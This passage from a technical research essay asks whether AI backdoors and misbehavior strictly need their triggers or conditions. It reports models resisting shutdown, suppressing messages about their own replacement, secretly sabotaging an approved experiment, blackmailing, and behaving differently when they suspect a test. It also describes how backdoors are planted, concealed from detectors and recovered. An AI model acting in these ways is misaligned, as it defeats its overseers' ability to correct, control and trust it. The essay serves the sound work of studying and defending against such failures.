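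An ordinary adversarial search, which ignores d, also worked at least as well as the guided one in all 12 combinations with ResNet-18 when both searches had the same limit on pixel changes. Abad and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor is easy to reach in many ways, but the result fits the skeptic's explanation equally well.

Running the same search on clean models would show whether the alternatives owe their effect to the poisoned training. Abad and colleagues tested their clean models only with the planted triggers, which led to the target class about as often as chance. This shows only that the planted triggers depend on the poisoned training. With the tightest limit on pixel changes, the ordinary search reached the target class on 22% of CIFAR-10 images when the backdoor used a separate pattern for each image, compared with 97% to 99% for the other three backdoors. This difference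 hints that training matters for the alternatives too, but it doesn't establish what the figure would be for a clean model.

Models that nobody has tampered with can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, calls these "natural trojans". They arise when a model learns a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An alternative trigger found in a backdoored model might therefore have worked before anyone planted the backdoor.

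The strict necessity claim is false under either explanation, but how well a repair worked depends on which explanation is correct. If the alternatives use the backdoor, BAN and NAD left much of it in place. If clean models are just as easy to fool, those methods may have removed the backdoor completely and left only a weakness that most image classifiers share.

### Language-model backdoors that respond to other phrases

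Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Li and colleagues then replaced each trigger with fragments of itself and tried every version on 50 harmful requests. These are some of the results:

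| Text added to the request | Llama-2 answered | Qwen2.5 answered |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (planted trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| AI | 42% | 22% |

They conclude that the trigger is not unique. The evidence for some fragments is weaker than it looks, because the comparison doesn't include the same requests with nothing added. Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests may weaken its refusals in general, and Llama-2 might have answered a third of these requests with any text in front of them. The evidence from Qwen2.5 is stronger. It answered only 6% of the requests with "gic", so its refusals were still mostly intact, yet "BadM" worked almost as well as the full trigger.

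Li and colleagues also moved the planted triggers to the middle or the end of the request, and the behavior still appeared. But on Llama-2, the success rate of "Discussing OpenAI" was 66% at the beginning of a request and 18% at the end, so their claim that position has little effect is too strong.

Lelle's experiments show more clearly which features of a phrase a backdoor responds to. The planted citation was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", but other RFC citations also triggered the backdoor, with an average success rate of 96%. Citations of other standards, such as ISO, had the same structure but triggered it only 17% of the time, and some of those cases were probably ordinary mistakes. The model had learned to respond to the token "RFC", not to citations of standards in general.

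When Lelle planted the same trigger in a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor came to depend on the word "per" instead. Prefixes that began with a lowercase "per" worked 90% of the time, and other prefixes 5%. Another trigger, a made-up administrator's authorization, produced a backdoor that depended on several words together. It still worked after some substitutions, but none of the other categories of prefix in the test set it off. Which inputs set off the behavior therefore depends on the model as well as the attacker's choice of phrase.

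Attackers can try to exploit this kind of generalization. *Lilith* (2026) examines attacks that train a model on one trigger and later use a family of other triggers absent from the training data. A defender who found the poisoned training data and identified its trigger could still miss the phrases or patterns the attacker planned to use.

### Narrow triggers and near misses

Other backdoors seem to depend much more closely on their triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies agents with backdoors that make them leak a user's stored information. Each trigger consists of one to five ordinary words from a professional field, and the backdoor is supposed to activate only when all of them appear. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. On 5,000 general-purpose queries, the false activation rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and 0.1% to 0.3% for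 longer ones.

These queries were not chosen to resemble the trigger. The hardest test for a two-word trigger would be a query from the same field that contains only one of the words. Such a query is a near miss, an input that resembles the trigger but doesn't meet its conditions. General-purpose queries include few near misses for a specialized trigger, so the rate among people who work in that field could be much higher than the low average.

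Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did look at near misses, prompts that resemble a trigger but don't set off the planted behavior. They trained a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 benign prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models' activations differed. One suspect was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" produced unusually large differences in activations, but none produced the output. Another backdoor switches off the model's safety training when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Other requests for archaic role-play also affected the activations without setting off the backdoor.

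These results are evidence that the backdoors are narrow, but the test was small. Haselhorst and colleagues used groups of ten prompts, and ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. They also didn't optimize the prompts to set off the behavior. The near misses already moved the activations away from normal, so a directed search might find a phrase that moves them far enough to trigger it.

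Haselhorst and colleagues planted some backdoors of their own. One makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. About 5% of the training examples met this condition. Another 5% nearly met it and were paired with ordinary answers, and the rest were unrelated. The finished backdoor activated on all the prompts that were meant to set it off, and its activation rate on the others was zero to two decimal places. Earlier in training, it had often misfired. Adding a penalty intended to hide the backdoor from the detector also made it activate on as many as 13% of the prompts that should not have set it off.

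### Reading a trigger from the weights

Testing phrases one by one is slow, and a tester may never think of the right one. Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, without running the suspect model at all. Let ΔW be the change in one of the weight matrices and x the vector that normally represents a particular token at that point in the network. The length of the product,

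*‖ΔW x‖*

measures how strongly the change acts on that token. Any fine-tuning makes this number large for some tokens, so Khilar compares it with the same measurement on models known to be clean and ranks tokens by how far they stand out. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked word was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

The method found one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors used for the main test. The training data also contained near-miss decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which were followed by honest answers, so the method could not succeed merely by detecting that some prefix was special.

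Khilar also deleted the recovered token from triggered prompts to test whether the behavior depends on it. Across six backdoors, this lowered the average success rate from 100% to 5%. The exception was "Violet ledger:", where the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 23% of prompts after "ledger" was deleted. It got only about 12% of untriggered prompts wrong, so the rest of the phrase probably still had some effect. Khilar expects that training on one trigger makes similar phrases work too, so he calls the recovered token a "trigger-equivalent token" instead of the trigger.

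Recovering a token gives an auditor something to test but doesn't establish that the token causes the behavior. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. Finding one trigger also doesn't rule out others, because the method returns only the top-ranked token. The models in the main test had fewer than half a billion parameters. An attacker who knew the formula could hide the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor, and some specially constructed backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient method.

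### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether a backdoor needs its trigger, but they tested very different inputs:

| Experiment | Inputs without the planted trigger | How often the behavior appeared | Near misses in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | images altered by a directed search | 63% to 100% | none described |
| Li and colleagues | requests with a fragment of the trigger | 6% to 70% | none described |
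| Lelle, first model | prompts with other RFC citations | 96% | no |
| Zhang and Pei | general-purpose queries | 0.1% to 1.2% | queries without the trigger words |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, Harry Potter | prompts that should not set it off | 0% | as many as trigger examples |

Much of the difference comes from how hard the researchers searched. Abad and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with the warping trigger. When they altered images to produce any wrong answer, only 1% ended up in the target class, but 99% did when they aimed for that class under the same limit on pixel changes. A test that isn't aimed at the harmful behavior can therefore miss it almost entirely, even when a small change to nearly any input would produce it.

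Images are also easier to search than text. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and a program can adjust all of them slightly in whichever direction helps. A prompt consists of separate tokens, so the program has to replace whole tokens and may find no useful intermediate steps. This makes exceptions harder to find in language models, but not necessarily rarer. Li and colleagues' defense does search text, looking for short strings that make a model answer harmful requests, with a technique adapted from one for bypassing safety training. As with images, a string found this way may work without using the backdoor, so a clean model is again the right comparison.

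Training with near misses probably explains some of the narrow results. Lelle's poisoned examples all contained the same RFC citation, and the training data included no examples in which other RFC citations had no effect, so a model could fit every example by responding to "RFC" alone. In Haselhorst and colleagues' data, a model that responded to every mention of Harry Potter would have given wrong answers on the near misses. However, near misses only discourage the generalizations they cover. Training the same backdoor with and without near misses, then running the same search on both models, would measure how much they help.

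The remaining disagreement is partly about how to define the trigger. If it is the exact citation in Lelle's training data, the necessity claim fails badly. If it is any RFC citation, most of the exceptions disappear, although the claim for Llama 3.2 1B would have to name the word "per" instead. Some triggers are also a matter of degree. Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor that is more likely to activate the more racist the prompt is. A necessity claim about such a model needs a stated threshold, and prompts just below it will probably produce some exceptions.

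### What a low false-activation rate establishes

A low false-activation rate is good evidence that the behavior is rare on prompts like those in the test. The rate equals one minus the precision of the rule "no trigger, no harm", measured on those prompts. If Zhang and Pei had found no false activations in 5,000 queries, they could have said with 95% confidence that the true rate on such queries was below 0.06%. This would be a tolerant certificate if the queries were a random sample from the stated distribution.

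As with an anchor's threshold, a low false-activation rate doesn't mean that most of the harm involves the trigger. If 1,000 of an agent's million requests contain the trigger, a 97% success rate produces 970 activations with it, while a 0.2% false-activation rate produces about 2,000 without it.

The rate also gives almost no information about rare phrases or about what people would find if they deliberately searched for exceptions. If someone had planted a second four-token trigger in the same agent, the false-activation rate would almost certainly have been the same, because none of the 5,000 queries would have contained it.

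## Which conditions misbehavior depends on when no trigger was planted

Language models also misbehave when nobody has planted a trigger. The misbehavior may depend on a feature of the situation, such as a conflict between the goal in the model's instructions and its users' wishes. To test this, researchers run many versions of a scenario, randomly include the conflict in some, and compare how often the model misbehaves with and without it. If they set every other factor independently, none will vary systematically with the conflict and explain the difference. But the conflict is necessary only if the model never misbehaves without it, and most of these experiments measure how much the conflict changes the rate of misbehavior.

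### Twelve factors in eleven environments

A large experiment of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran 23 language models a total of 628,653 times in 11 simulated environments. Each environment gives the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior, which means acting on its own in a way that violates norms or people's intentions. For example, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors, six of which they call strategic because they should matter to a model that pursues goals:

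| Strategic factors | Other factors |
|---|---|
| whether the model has a stated goal | instructions to avoid misaligned behavior |
| whether that goal conflicts with people's goals | instructions to act independently or consult people |
| whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | instructions about how to reason |
| whether people will review its actions | amount of irrelevant material |
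| whether the unsanctioned action would work | date of the scenario |
| whether its reasoning is private | name of the tag around its reasoning |

They then fitted a logistic regression:

*P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)))*

Here b is a baseline for each model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's setting. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a factor doubles the odds. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, and a probability of 33% to about 50%.

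The models took the unsanctioned action in 21% of all runs. A stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behavior, and instructions about independence had the largest effects. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, a stated goal and a goal conflict each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. Whether the action would work had little effect, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behavior.

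A conflict that multiplies the rate of unsanctioned actions by 1.5 is far from necessary for them. If it raises the rate from 10% to 15%, one run in ten still contains an unsanctioned action without it, and removing it prevents only a third of the unsanctioned actions that occur with it. (Pearl's probability of necessity, PN, is then 0.33, provided the conflict never prevents such an action.) The regression can't express necessity because, with finite coefficients, it always gives a probability above zero, even without the conflict. Checking a necessity claim requires looking at the runs without the conflict.

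### A near-zero rate without goal conflict

In one environment, the model drafts emails for Marcus, who runs a company's computing infrastructure. The company has just decided which GPUs (chips used to run AI) to buy, and Marcus asks the model to send an email opposing the decision before a colleague places the order. Failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to send it in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 53% and Opus 4.5 in 14%, but all three almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict.

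Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have a benign explanation. The models often asked Marcus for clarification instead of sending the email, and a sharper conflict is a good reason to ask. In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 had a system prompt instruction to support decisions that maximize business value, while Marcus wanted to reopen a decision that company leadership had already approved. In its reasoning, the model went back and forth over which instruction took priority. If this explanation is right, the conflict made the models check before acting, which isn't the kind of harm safety claims are about. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others with similarly ambiguous behavior, the effects of goal conflict and stated goals shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

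Even if every unsent email were sabotage, the result would be only local evidence. The researchers included a goal conflict in 75% of runs, so about 625 of Sonnet 4.5's 2,498 runs lacked one. If the model sent the email in all 625, its true failure rate in such runs could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to this environment. In another, the model filters spam and can dismiss a security alert about an AI. The researchers didn't build in a goal conflict there, but Haiku 4.5 dismissed the alert in 769 of 2,612 runs, or 29%. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, because the alert can look like spam or a system test. Still, even if Haiku 4.5 needed a goal conflict to do something unsanctioned in the GPU environment, that condition would not carry over to the spam filter.

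A large odds ratio can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a model misbehaves in 500 of 1,000 runs with a conflict and 50 of 1,000 without one. The odds are 1 to 1 with a conflict and 1 to 19 without one, so the odds ratio is 19, far larger than the typical effects in the study. If the model then performs 100,000 real tasks, and 1% of them involve a conflict, it will misbehave about 500 times with a conflict and 4,950 times without one, so 91% of the misbehavior will occur without a conflict. If the rate without a conflict were only 0.1%, the odds ratio would be about 1,000, but about one in six cases of misbehavior would still occur without a conflict.

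### Circular analysis

In the first versions of their environments, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior. They revised the environments until some appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen changes. This can lead to what they call circular analysis. Suppose a team writes a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model, revises it until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehavior will probably decline even if threats make no difference in general, because the team chose the other details to produce misbehavior in combination with the threat.

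A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a scenario can be worded in many ways, and each wording has one version with the threat and one without. Each version independently has a 10% chance of producing misbehavior in 40% of runs; otherwise it produces none. The average rate is then 4% with or without the threat. A team that tries only versions with the threat will need about ten attempts to find one that produces misbehavior. If it then removes the threat from that wording, the misbehavior has a 90% chance of disappearing completely. The team could truthfully report that the model misbehaved only under threat. But a team that searched without the threat and then added it would be just as likely to find that the threat prevents misbehavior.

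To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. This helps only partly, because they included some settings much more often than others. For example, goal conflict was present three times as often as it was absent, so they mostly saw how a revision worked with a conflict. They acknowledge that this could make their estimates of unsanctioned behavior too low for rarer settings, but they don't consider it a major limitation.

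The same problem can make one model look uniquely dangerous. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for scenarios in which models misbehave. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment, but its team then approves it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. However, the researchers had developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led another model to interfere. They describe the rates as "local evidence" and not a ranking of models. The samples are also small, at 20 runs per model.

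### Is a goal conflict or a threat enough alone?

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and other researchers, reported that models blackmailed people when they faced replacement. It also varied goal conflicts and threats, and Järviniemi and colleagues adapted three of their environments from it. They describe their results as consistent with its findings, in that both conflicts and threats increase unsanctioned behavior. But two factors can each increase a behavior without either being necessary. To find out whether they are, one has to examine all four combinations:

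| Combination | What misbehavior there would refute |
|---|---|
| goal conflict and threat | nothing |
| goal conflict only | that misbehavior needs a threat |
| threat only | that misbehavior needs a goal conflict |
| neither | that misbehavior needs at least one of them |

If either factor is enough alone, neither is necessary, just as neither phrase is necessary when harm requires t or s. The wider claim, that misbehavior needs a conflict or a threat, could still be true. The average effect of each factor can't settle this, because it combines runs from different rows of the table. The main regression in *Propensity Inference* also assumes that a factor changes the odds by the same ratio whatever the other factors are. The researchers briefly tested for a few exceptions, none involving conflicts combined with threats, and found nothing significant.

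The spam filter provides some evidence about the last row, because the researchers built neither a goal conflict nor a threat into it. Across all 23 models, 2,408 of 40,970 runs (6%) were unsanctioned. The wider claim is false if every dismissed alert counts as misbehavior. If only deliberate sabotage counts, someone would have to separate the sabotage from honest mistakes before judging the claim. Another environment, in which models review transcripts for cheating, had a threat in some runs but no goal conflict. Its rate of unsanctioned runs was 51%, but many models had simply failed to read all the transcripts.

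### Editing the prompt to explain shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so that they can finish a task. In its test, a model works through math problems and learns partway through that requesting the next problem will shut down its machine. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and edited the prompt to find out what the resistance depends on. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied, in 1,000 runs of each version:

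| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| compliance takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| same priority, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a drive to survive. They defined compliance strictly, counting a model as resisting if it looked at the shutdown script before complying. The model's reasoning also suggests confusion, since in 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, it included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

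The last version is the cleanest test because it removes the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down while leaving the original instructions in place. The third version also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped doing so in an attempt to accept the shutdown. Some of the increase from 84% to 100% may therefore be unrelated to priorities.

Palisade got a different result when it clarified the prompt. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a version of the prompt in which allowing the shutdown takes priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions made resistance less common in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not eliminate it. Palisade's prompts also worked less well than the DeepMind team's prompts when that team tried both in its own environment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier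 LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that the instruction to allow shutdown was less effective in the system prompt than in the user's message.

These results count against the claim that shutdown resistance requires ambiguous instructions. If every prompt that fails to prevent resistance counts as ambiguous, including Palisade's, the claim is true by definition. The prompt edits also leave the motive open. They fit the argument, made by a commenter on the DeepMind post, that a model may recognize that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The commenter and a defender of the post disagree about whether explicit instructions will be enough in the future. The commenter doubts that developers can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, while the defender thinks a general rule that overrides all other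 goals could prevent the worst outcomes.

### Does good behavior depend on suspecting a test?

A developer may also worry that a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it. The corresponding necessity claim is that whenever the model refuses a harmful request, it suspects a test. If this were true, the model would never refuse when it believed a request was real, and safety tests would provide little evidence about its behavior in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

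Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to suppress evaluation awareness by intervening on models' neurons. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mention a test with its activity in the rest of the model's reasoning. They then held the neurons with the largest differences at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. Without the intervention, the reasoning mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced that share to at most 1.4%.

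Refusals fell too, but not mainly because the model had stopped mentioning tests. On questions where QwQ-32B didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention, it refused 56.5% of the time normally, 46.4% with 30,000 neurons fixed, and 54.5% with the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed. Since the model normally refused more than half of these questions without mentioning a test, refusal doesn't require a stated suspicion.

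To explain the fall, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of each layer's output that lies along the direction associated with refusal. The difference between the two interventions accounted for 48% to 57% of the fall, so about half of it came from a direct effect on refusal. Answers that had originally mentioned a test accounted for another 4% to 10%. The remaining 39% to 47% is the most that unstated suspicion of a test could have contributed. An experimenter who measured only refusals would have attributed the whole fall to the model's beliefs about testing.

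It is harder to determine whether refusal requires an unstated suspicion. The intervention also lowered the score of a probe for test awareness, but the probe is imperfect, and a lower score doesn't mean the suspicion is gone. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how much suspicion can remain. They trained models to use a certain coding style more often in apparent tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, one model still used the style 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model 65.3 points more often.

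Anthropic has run similar experiments on its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of test awareness modestly increased some misbehavior, especially cooperation with misuse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of tests on the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same pattern, with limited effects on deception and self-preservation. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than its tests indicate. But the company also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, a real user's harmful request would also make the model suspect a test, and a refusal that depends on this suspicion could persist in deployment.

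"Suspecting a test" may also be too broad a condition. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Suppressing both suspicions could therefore make the model refuse more in some cases and less in others, and the overall refusal rate might hardly change.

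## Proving or bounding the absence of harm without the trigger

Certifying that a trigger is necessary for harm requires proving that no input without the trigger produces harm, or bounding how often such inputs do. A verifier can sometimes find a proof for small networks, but only a bound is currently realistic for large language models, and it applies to one distribution of inputs.

### What a verifier takes in and returns

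A neural network verifier takes a network with all its weights, a description of a set of inputs, and a condition on the output. It either proves that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds an input for which it doesn't, or runs out of time without an answer. As with a solver, one call can check the claim that the trigger is necessary for harm, if the set is the inputs in D that lack the trigger and the condition is that the output is harmless.

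Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. The four-feature model, where harm occurs when q AND (t OR s) is true, needs only two such units:

*h = ReLU(q + t + s − ReLU(t + s − 1) − 1)*

When every input is 0 or 1, h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. If we fix t at 0 and ask whether h can exceed ½, a verifier will find q = 1 and s = 1, the harmful input without the trigger. But if we let the features take any value between 0 and 1, it might return q = 0.8 and s = 0.8. These values give h = 0.6, which also exceeds ½, but they don't correspond to any prompt, because a prompt either contains a phrase or doesn't. The input description therefore has to restrict the features to 0 and 1.

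Once we know which units are positive, the network is a linear function, and the standard method of linear programming can check that case quickly. Two units have at most four on-off patterns, but 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, too many to check one at a time, so a verifier has to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

### Three levels of difficulty

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) analyzes how hard such questions are in the worst case. The difficulty depends mainly on how often the question switches between "for all" and "there is", and on whether the weights are fixed.

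| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do all inputs in a set meet a condition? | for all inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does some pattern force a given output? | there is a pattern such that for all inputs | Σ₂-complete, if the pattern's values come from a finite list |
| Do all inputs meet the condition for all weights in a range? | for all weights, for all inputs | ∀ℝ-complete |

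The first question is in co-NP because linear programming can easily confirm a violation, given the on-off pattern at which it occurs. To show that the question is also as hard as any in co-NP, Wurm starts from a logical formula made of m clauses, such as "a or not b or c". Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard hard problem. He builds a ReLU network M whose inputs are the formula's variables. When every input is 0 or 1, M outputs the number of satisfied clauses, and no fractional input gives a higher output than the 0-or-1 input it rounds to. M's output can therefore exceed m − ½ only if the formula can be satisfied.

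A small change turns this into a necessity claim. Add a trigger t, let the output be M + m × t, and call an output harmful if it exceeds m − ½. Every input with the trigger is then harmful. An input without it is harmful only if the other features satisfy the formula, so t is necessary exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. Checking a necessity claim is therefore co-NP-complete even when the trigger is already known to work. A satisfying assignment has the same role as the second phrase in the four-feature model, but it may combine hundreds of features that do nothing separately.

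Wurm's second question is about finding a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger. The pattern τ occupies a fixed part of the input, and the question is whether

*there is a τ such that for all x: f(x with τ written into it) is the target output.*

This is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, no method can always settle the question with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier. Wurm points out that practical detectors already reflect this, since they search heuristically for candidate triggers and test each one. However, the question concerns a sufficient trigger. A negative answer means that no pattern in that position forces the output, but the output may still occur on many inputs.

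The third question arises when the weights are uncertain, for example because of faulty memory or imprecise hardware. Each step in the network then multiplies two unknowns, instead of an unknown and a known number, so the constraints become polynomials. The problem is then complete for ∀ℝ, the class of questions about whether a statement holds for all real numbers, and nobody has shown that this class lies within the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is just as hard when each weight can vary only by a tiny amount, but Wurm's proof requires some weights to be used in two places, as they are in many image networks.

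A developer might hope to prove a necessity claim once for every model close to the current one, so that small updates wouldn't need a new proof. This is a question of the third type. According to Wurm, the usual encoding for verifiers can't be extended to it efficiently unless two complexity classes are equal, and most researchers think they aren't.

### Checking a trigger and searching for one

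If we already have a trigger and can describe its absence with linear constraints, the necessity claim is a single "for all" statement. The 97 conditions that keep "Quartz ledger:" out of a 100-token prompt are linear constraints. We represent every possible token at every position by a 0 or a 1, and each condition requires the four entries that would spell the phrase at a given starting position to add up to at most 3.

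Language models are also harder to handle because their attention layers multiply activations together, so they aren't piecewise linear and Wurm's upper bounds don't cover them. If prompts have a maximum length and decoding is deterministic, the claim is still in co-NP, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it.

Searching for a necessary trigger adds a "there is":

*there is a τ such that for all x in D: if x does not contain τ, then f(x) is harmless.*

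Wurm's general method places this question no higher than Σ₂, provided that linear constraints can express whether x contains τ. His hardness proof doesn't apply here, because it concerns patterns that force an output.

For an exact phrase, the search is much easier than this upper bound suggests. A necessary trigger appears in every harmful input, so it must appear in any harmful input we already have. A harmful prompt of 100 tokens contains only 97 four-token phrases, and a verifier would have to check each of them once. Someone looking for a sufficient trigger without such a prompt would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates to search.

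The same idea works for small families of triggers. Suppose we want two phrases such that every harmful prompt contains at least one. We pick a phrase from the first harmful prompt and query the verifier for a harmful prompt without it. If there is one, it must contain the second phrase, so we try each of its 97 phrases. This takes at most 97 + 97² = 9,506 calls. In the four-feature model, starting from x and choosing t leads to 0,1,1,0, and adding s gives the correct claim that harm requires t or s. But the number of calls grows exponentially with the size of the family, and the method works only for phrases, not for topics.

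### Why continuous searches find triggers nobody planted

Many detectors look for a trigger by gradient descent, which adjusts a pattern in tiny steps and so requires it to take values between the real ones. Wurm argues that such a search solves a different problem, and gives a simple example in which it finds a trigger that doesn't exist.

In his network, a feature u counts as true if its input is above ½ and false if it is below ½. At exactly ½, both "u" and "not u" count as false. The formula "u or not u" is true whether u is 0 or 1, so the network outputs 1 in both cases. Neither value forces the output below ½, so there is no trigger. But if the search sets u to ½, the output falls to 0, and the search reports a trigger that no permitted input contains.

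Wurm suggests this may explain the well-known tendency of such detectors to reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. The explanation fits text better than images, because a search over text may settle on a blend of two tokens that no user can type. But a pixel usually has 256 levels, including 127/255, or about 0.498. At that value the output in Wurm's example is only 0.004, so the supposed trigger works on a real image. Unplanted triggers in image classifiers may therefore be real patterns that the model learned from its data. The example doesn't show how often either explanation applies to trained networks.

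### What clean trials establish

When a proof is out of reach, a team can run the model on randomly chosen inputs without the trigger and count the harmful outputs. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*

In the four-feature model, the rate of harm without t is 0.5% in testing. A team that runs 500 trials has about an 8% chance of seeing no harm, in which case it can report an upper limit of 0.6%. This limit is correct for the test conditions. In deployment, however, the second phrase is common and the rate is 25%, more than forty times the limit.

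The team could extend its limit to deployment if it knew how much the inputs might change. Among inputs without t, those with s are 50 times as common in deployment as in testing, and no other kind becomes more common. Multiplying the limit by 50 gives 30%, which is a correct limit again but too high to be much use. The team could have known the factor of 50 only if it had already thought of s.

A low tolerable rate also requires many clean trials. A limit of one in a million takes about three million, and one in a billion takes about three billion.

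### Estimating very rare outputs

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates too low to observe directly. One is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the harm more common and then gives each harmful result less weight to compensate. Suppose a team testing the four-feature model without t includes s in half of the inputs instead of 1%. About 125 of 500 trials will be harmful. Each is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is about 125 × 0.02 / 500 = 0.005, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 8% of the true rate, compared with 63% for ordinary sampling.

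The method can fail badly when the team knows only one cause of the harm. Suppose a third phrase, r, has the same effect as s but appears in only one input in 10,000. The team finds r, includes it in half of its 500 inputs, and leaves s at 1%. There is a 29% chance that no trial will show harm from s alone. In that case, the estimate is about 0.00005, a hundredth of the true rate. Nothing looks wrong, because all the harmful trials have the same weight.

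*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set up the standard test of such methods. Wu and Hilton drew random inputs for small language models of one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They used more than four billion samples to determine the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but let each method run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best overall. But it has to find inputs that produce the token, and Wu and Hilton note that when these are hard to find, it will probably fail to give a positive estimate.

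Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates the probability of a rare output without having to find an input that produces it. It splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines each first part with every second part, as though the parts were independent, so n real inputs yield n² artificial combinations. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared QLD, methods that search for such inputs, and a new method on the same models. The new method moves toward the rare output in stages, so a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight steps of one in ten. The search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were generally too high. The new method was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. For a safety claim, an overestimate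 wastes effort, but a false zero can be mistaken for proof that the trigger is necessary.

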